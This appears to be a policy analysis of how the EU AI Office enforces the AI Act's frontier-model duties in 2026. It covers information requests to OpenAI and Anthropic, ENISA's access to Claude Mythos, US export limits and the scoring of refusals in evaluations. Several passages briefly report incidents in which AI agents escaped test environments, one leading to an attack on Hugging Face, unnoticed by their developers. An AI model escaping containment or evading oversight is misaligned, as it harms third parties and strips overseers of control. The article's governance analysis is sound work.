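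According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission's safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Answers to the last question could be especially revealing. The public knows of Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A regulator that asks every company for such advice doesn't have to rely on companies publishing it voluntarily.

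Mätzler says the Office's approach before August was "very cooperative", and that its first "simple request for information" was less simple than its name. According to Mondaq, a request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the August questions had covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the Office had judged them insufficient before it sent both companies formal requests. The Office's ability to send formal requests is a small but real difference from the voluntary system, in which an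 institute that gets a poor answer can only ask again.

The Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. Virkkunen revealed this in Lisbon three days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the Office, but said it still had no overall picture. Officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

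That was more than three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Even with a duty to report incidents, a company can only report those it has noticed, and Anthropic had missed one of its own since April. To find incidents that companies miss, the Office would need to check monitoring records itself or hear from someone inside the company. Its channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models might give it some evidence the developers haven't selected.

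On 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

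If the Commission opens proceedings, the main legal issue is likely to be the exemption for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption means the Act does not cover the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case looks strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released when the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI might answer that the Commission had no enforcement powers at the time.

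### Five months to get Claude Mythos

The EU's best-known attempt to get access to a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, began before the EU had the power to require access. It had to start by asking for a meeting, whereas UK AISI had tested the model before its launch in April 2026.

By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without concrete talks on access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. OpenAI had meanwhile voluntarily offered access to its new model. The EU received GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, that month.

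The EU was seeking access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than for the AI Office. In late May officials flew to San Francisco to discuss joining Project Glasswing, a group of mostly American companies that were using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the EU was using the model. This worry was reasonable, because an agency that used Mythos to test a government network might reveal the network's weaknesses to a foreign company.

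On 1 June the Commission welcomed "potential future access" to Anthropic's Mythos model, and CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* named ENISA as the expected recipient. ENISA said Anthropic had made an offer but they were still settling the conditions. The American government also had to approve. It had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments to keep its technological lead, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

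By 10 September, ENISA had access to the newer Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). This took five months of negotiation, according to the title of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months by then (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had begun to reach customers only a week earlier.

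The breakthrough came less than six weeks after access to models became mandatory "where necessary", in Virkkunen's words, and the threat of a formal demand may well have helped. The timing proves little, though, because the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and Washington's attitude also had to change. The months before August are more informative, because the EU had no right to insist on access then, and it got one company's models promptly but waited five months for another's.

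ENISA's access also did not amount to a check of Anthropic's safety case. Finding holes in European software is useful and will teach ENISA a lot about what the model can do in cyberattacks. But checking the company's tests means asking whether Anthropic tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and whether its safeguards hold, for biological weapons and loss of control as well as for hacking. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the Office could use ENISA's findings in an evaluation, but it would still have to conduct one.

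### The American cut-off in June

In June 2026, while the EU was still negotiating, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its strongest models to Americans. The European Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)), but had no obvious way to do more. The EU's strongest threat against a foreign developer is to bar its model from the European market, but that threat has no force when the developer's own government has already done so.

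If the Commission demands access to Heron for an evaluation while American law forbids its developer to share the model with foreigners, the developer will have to disobey one or the other. If its staff, offices and chips are in the United States, it will almost certainly disobey the Commission and contest the fine later. If it has also withdrawn Heron from Europe, or never offered it there, it can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

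An agreement between the EU and the United States would help more than a larger fine. The United States could exempt foreign regulators from such an order, or let European experts test a model on American premises. Either way, the EU's checks would still depend on an American decision, as UK AISI's did when the White House asked companies to hold back their newest models that autumn.

The EU can still regulate companies based outside Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered its questions, and they have good commercial reasons to keep doing so while they want European customers. The gap concerns models that aren't available in Europe but can still harm Europeans. A criminal elsewhere could use one against a hospital in Lyon, or an agent could escape from a test in California and break into a server in Frankfurt. The Commission would then have to rely on what the developer or another government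 chose to tell it.

### Plans for more capacity

In July 2026 the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced models can create a way to exploit a software flaw in minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. If attacks become that cheap, it makes sense to begin with cyber expertise. But the plan will do less to help officials judge a biology test, which would require different specialists and sometimes secret information.

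In November, Finland and Estonia made a broader request for "an independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, presumably because they thought Europe didn't already have one. Hungary's plan to place cleared experts inside laboratories would need even more specialists and probably new legislation.

The AI Office is also working out what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, and it has invited experts to a workshop on the subject (European Commission). Good requirements could improve many tests without the Office running any of them. But the Code exempts companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, so if the Office sets the standard so high that only a handful of firms meet it, more companies will be able to claim the exemption. The Office should therefore raise the standard no faster than the supply of evaluators grows, or tighten the exemption at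 the same time.

### Whose definition of safe

Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Arab48 reports that she pointed to rules covering a model's whole life, the panel's advice, and officials' guidance to companies on how to evaluate a model and for how long. Maria Federica Martino Lena doubts that tools for seeing more of a company's evidence are enough, because the company has already decided what the evidence means.

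Her best example is how OpenAI scored refusals when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so OpenAI counted refusals as successes. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose Heron is given 100 hacking tasks and solves 30, fails 30 and refuses 40.

| How the company counts refusals | Heron's score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 70% |
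| Left out of the total | 50% |
| As failures | 30% |

If the company's top danger tier starts at 50%, Heron is in that tier under the first two rules and well below it under the third. Another developer could report 30% for a model that behaved exactly like Heron, and officials comparing the two reports would think the other developer's model was much safer.

OpenAI chose the most cautious rule and disclosed it. Martino Lena complains that OpenAI's safety document doesn't distinguish this choice from a purely technical one, and that no law requires the company to do so. Still, an alert official should notice a rule like this one in a signatory's Model Report. The Office could also settle the matter by giving the 40 refused tasks to a helpful-only version of Heron and seeing how many it solved.

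Experiments can't settle how much danger is acceptable. Suppose one developer will release a model with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a major attack, and another will accept at most 1 in 10,000. Better testing might improve both developers' estimates of the risk, but it wouldn't show which limit is right. The criticism is strongest on this point, because the Code requires each company to set and justify its own limit, and the Office has not yet said publicly that any company's limit is too lax.

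Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgements arise. Each company would record what it decided at each point and why, so officials could see which company differed from the rest. This would be cheap and would leave companies free to change their methods. But the company that differs may be the only careful one, and if every developer relaxed its limits together, officials would see nothing unusual in the comparison. At some point officials have to say what they will not accept. Article 55 lets them do this because it requires a company to reduce its risks enough to comply with the law, not just with its own policy.

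Virkkunen has not yet set out such a standard in her public remarks. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If applied as a rule, this would favour the company that says least about its system's dangers. In Lisbon she described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, but only the Code calls for it. If the Office enforced such testing as a legal obligation against Meta, which never signed the Code, Meta could fairly repeat its complaint that officials were adding duties the legislators had not passed.

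Virkkunen is probably right that the Commission can obtain most of the evidence it needs, at least for models on sale in Europe. But the Office has no record of decisions from which a company could learn that its evidence was not good enough.

### What would show that the duty works

The most convincing step would be for the Office's own testers, or experts it appoints, to evaluate a frontier model and compare their results with the company's. This would be worth doing even if it confirmed the company's results, because every developer would then know that someone might repeat its tests. The Office should check at least one model without waiting for an incident, since a company that expects a check only after an incident has less reason to be careful beforehand.

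Objections from officials might also change what a company does. The Office could reject a signatory's claim that a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one and make the company bring in outside evaluators. It could also find that a safety margin was too small, and the company might then limit a release to vetted customers. Acting against a developer that hasn't signed the Code would be harder, because the Office would have to show that the company's testing fell short of Article 55 itself.

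The Office also needs access quickly. If it asks for access to Heron on the day it receives the Model Report, it should have a working connection within days. After a wait like the one for Mythos, it would be testing a model that the public had used for months and that the developer might already have replaced. Another sign of how well the Office can check the companies will be whether the developer tells officials the next time an agent escapes from a test, or they learn about it from a newspaper.

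A formal case over the summer's incidents would be useful even if the Commission lost. If a court ruled that the Act doesn't cover such tests, legislators would know what to amend, whereas years of letters between lawyers would leave the Act's scope unclear.

Fines alone are a poor measure of whether the Office is checking the companies' tests. If it never fines anyone, outsiders can't tell whether companies test properly because they expect to be caught otherwise, or whether the Office never looks. The Office could remove much of the doubt, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many evaluations it has started, Model Reports it has challenged and exemptions it has refused. The six months that Touzet thought would set the pattern for enforcement end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would still fall within them.
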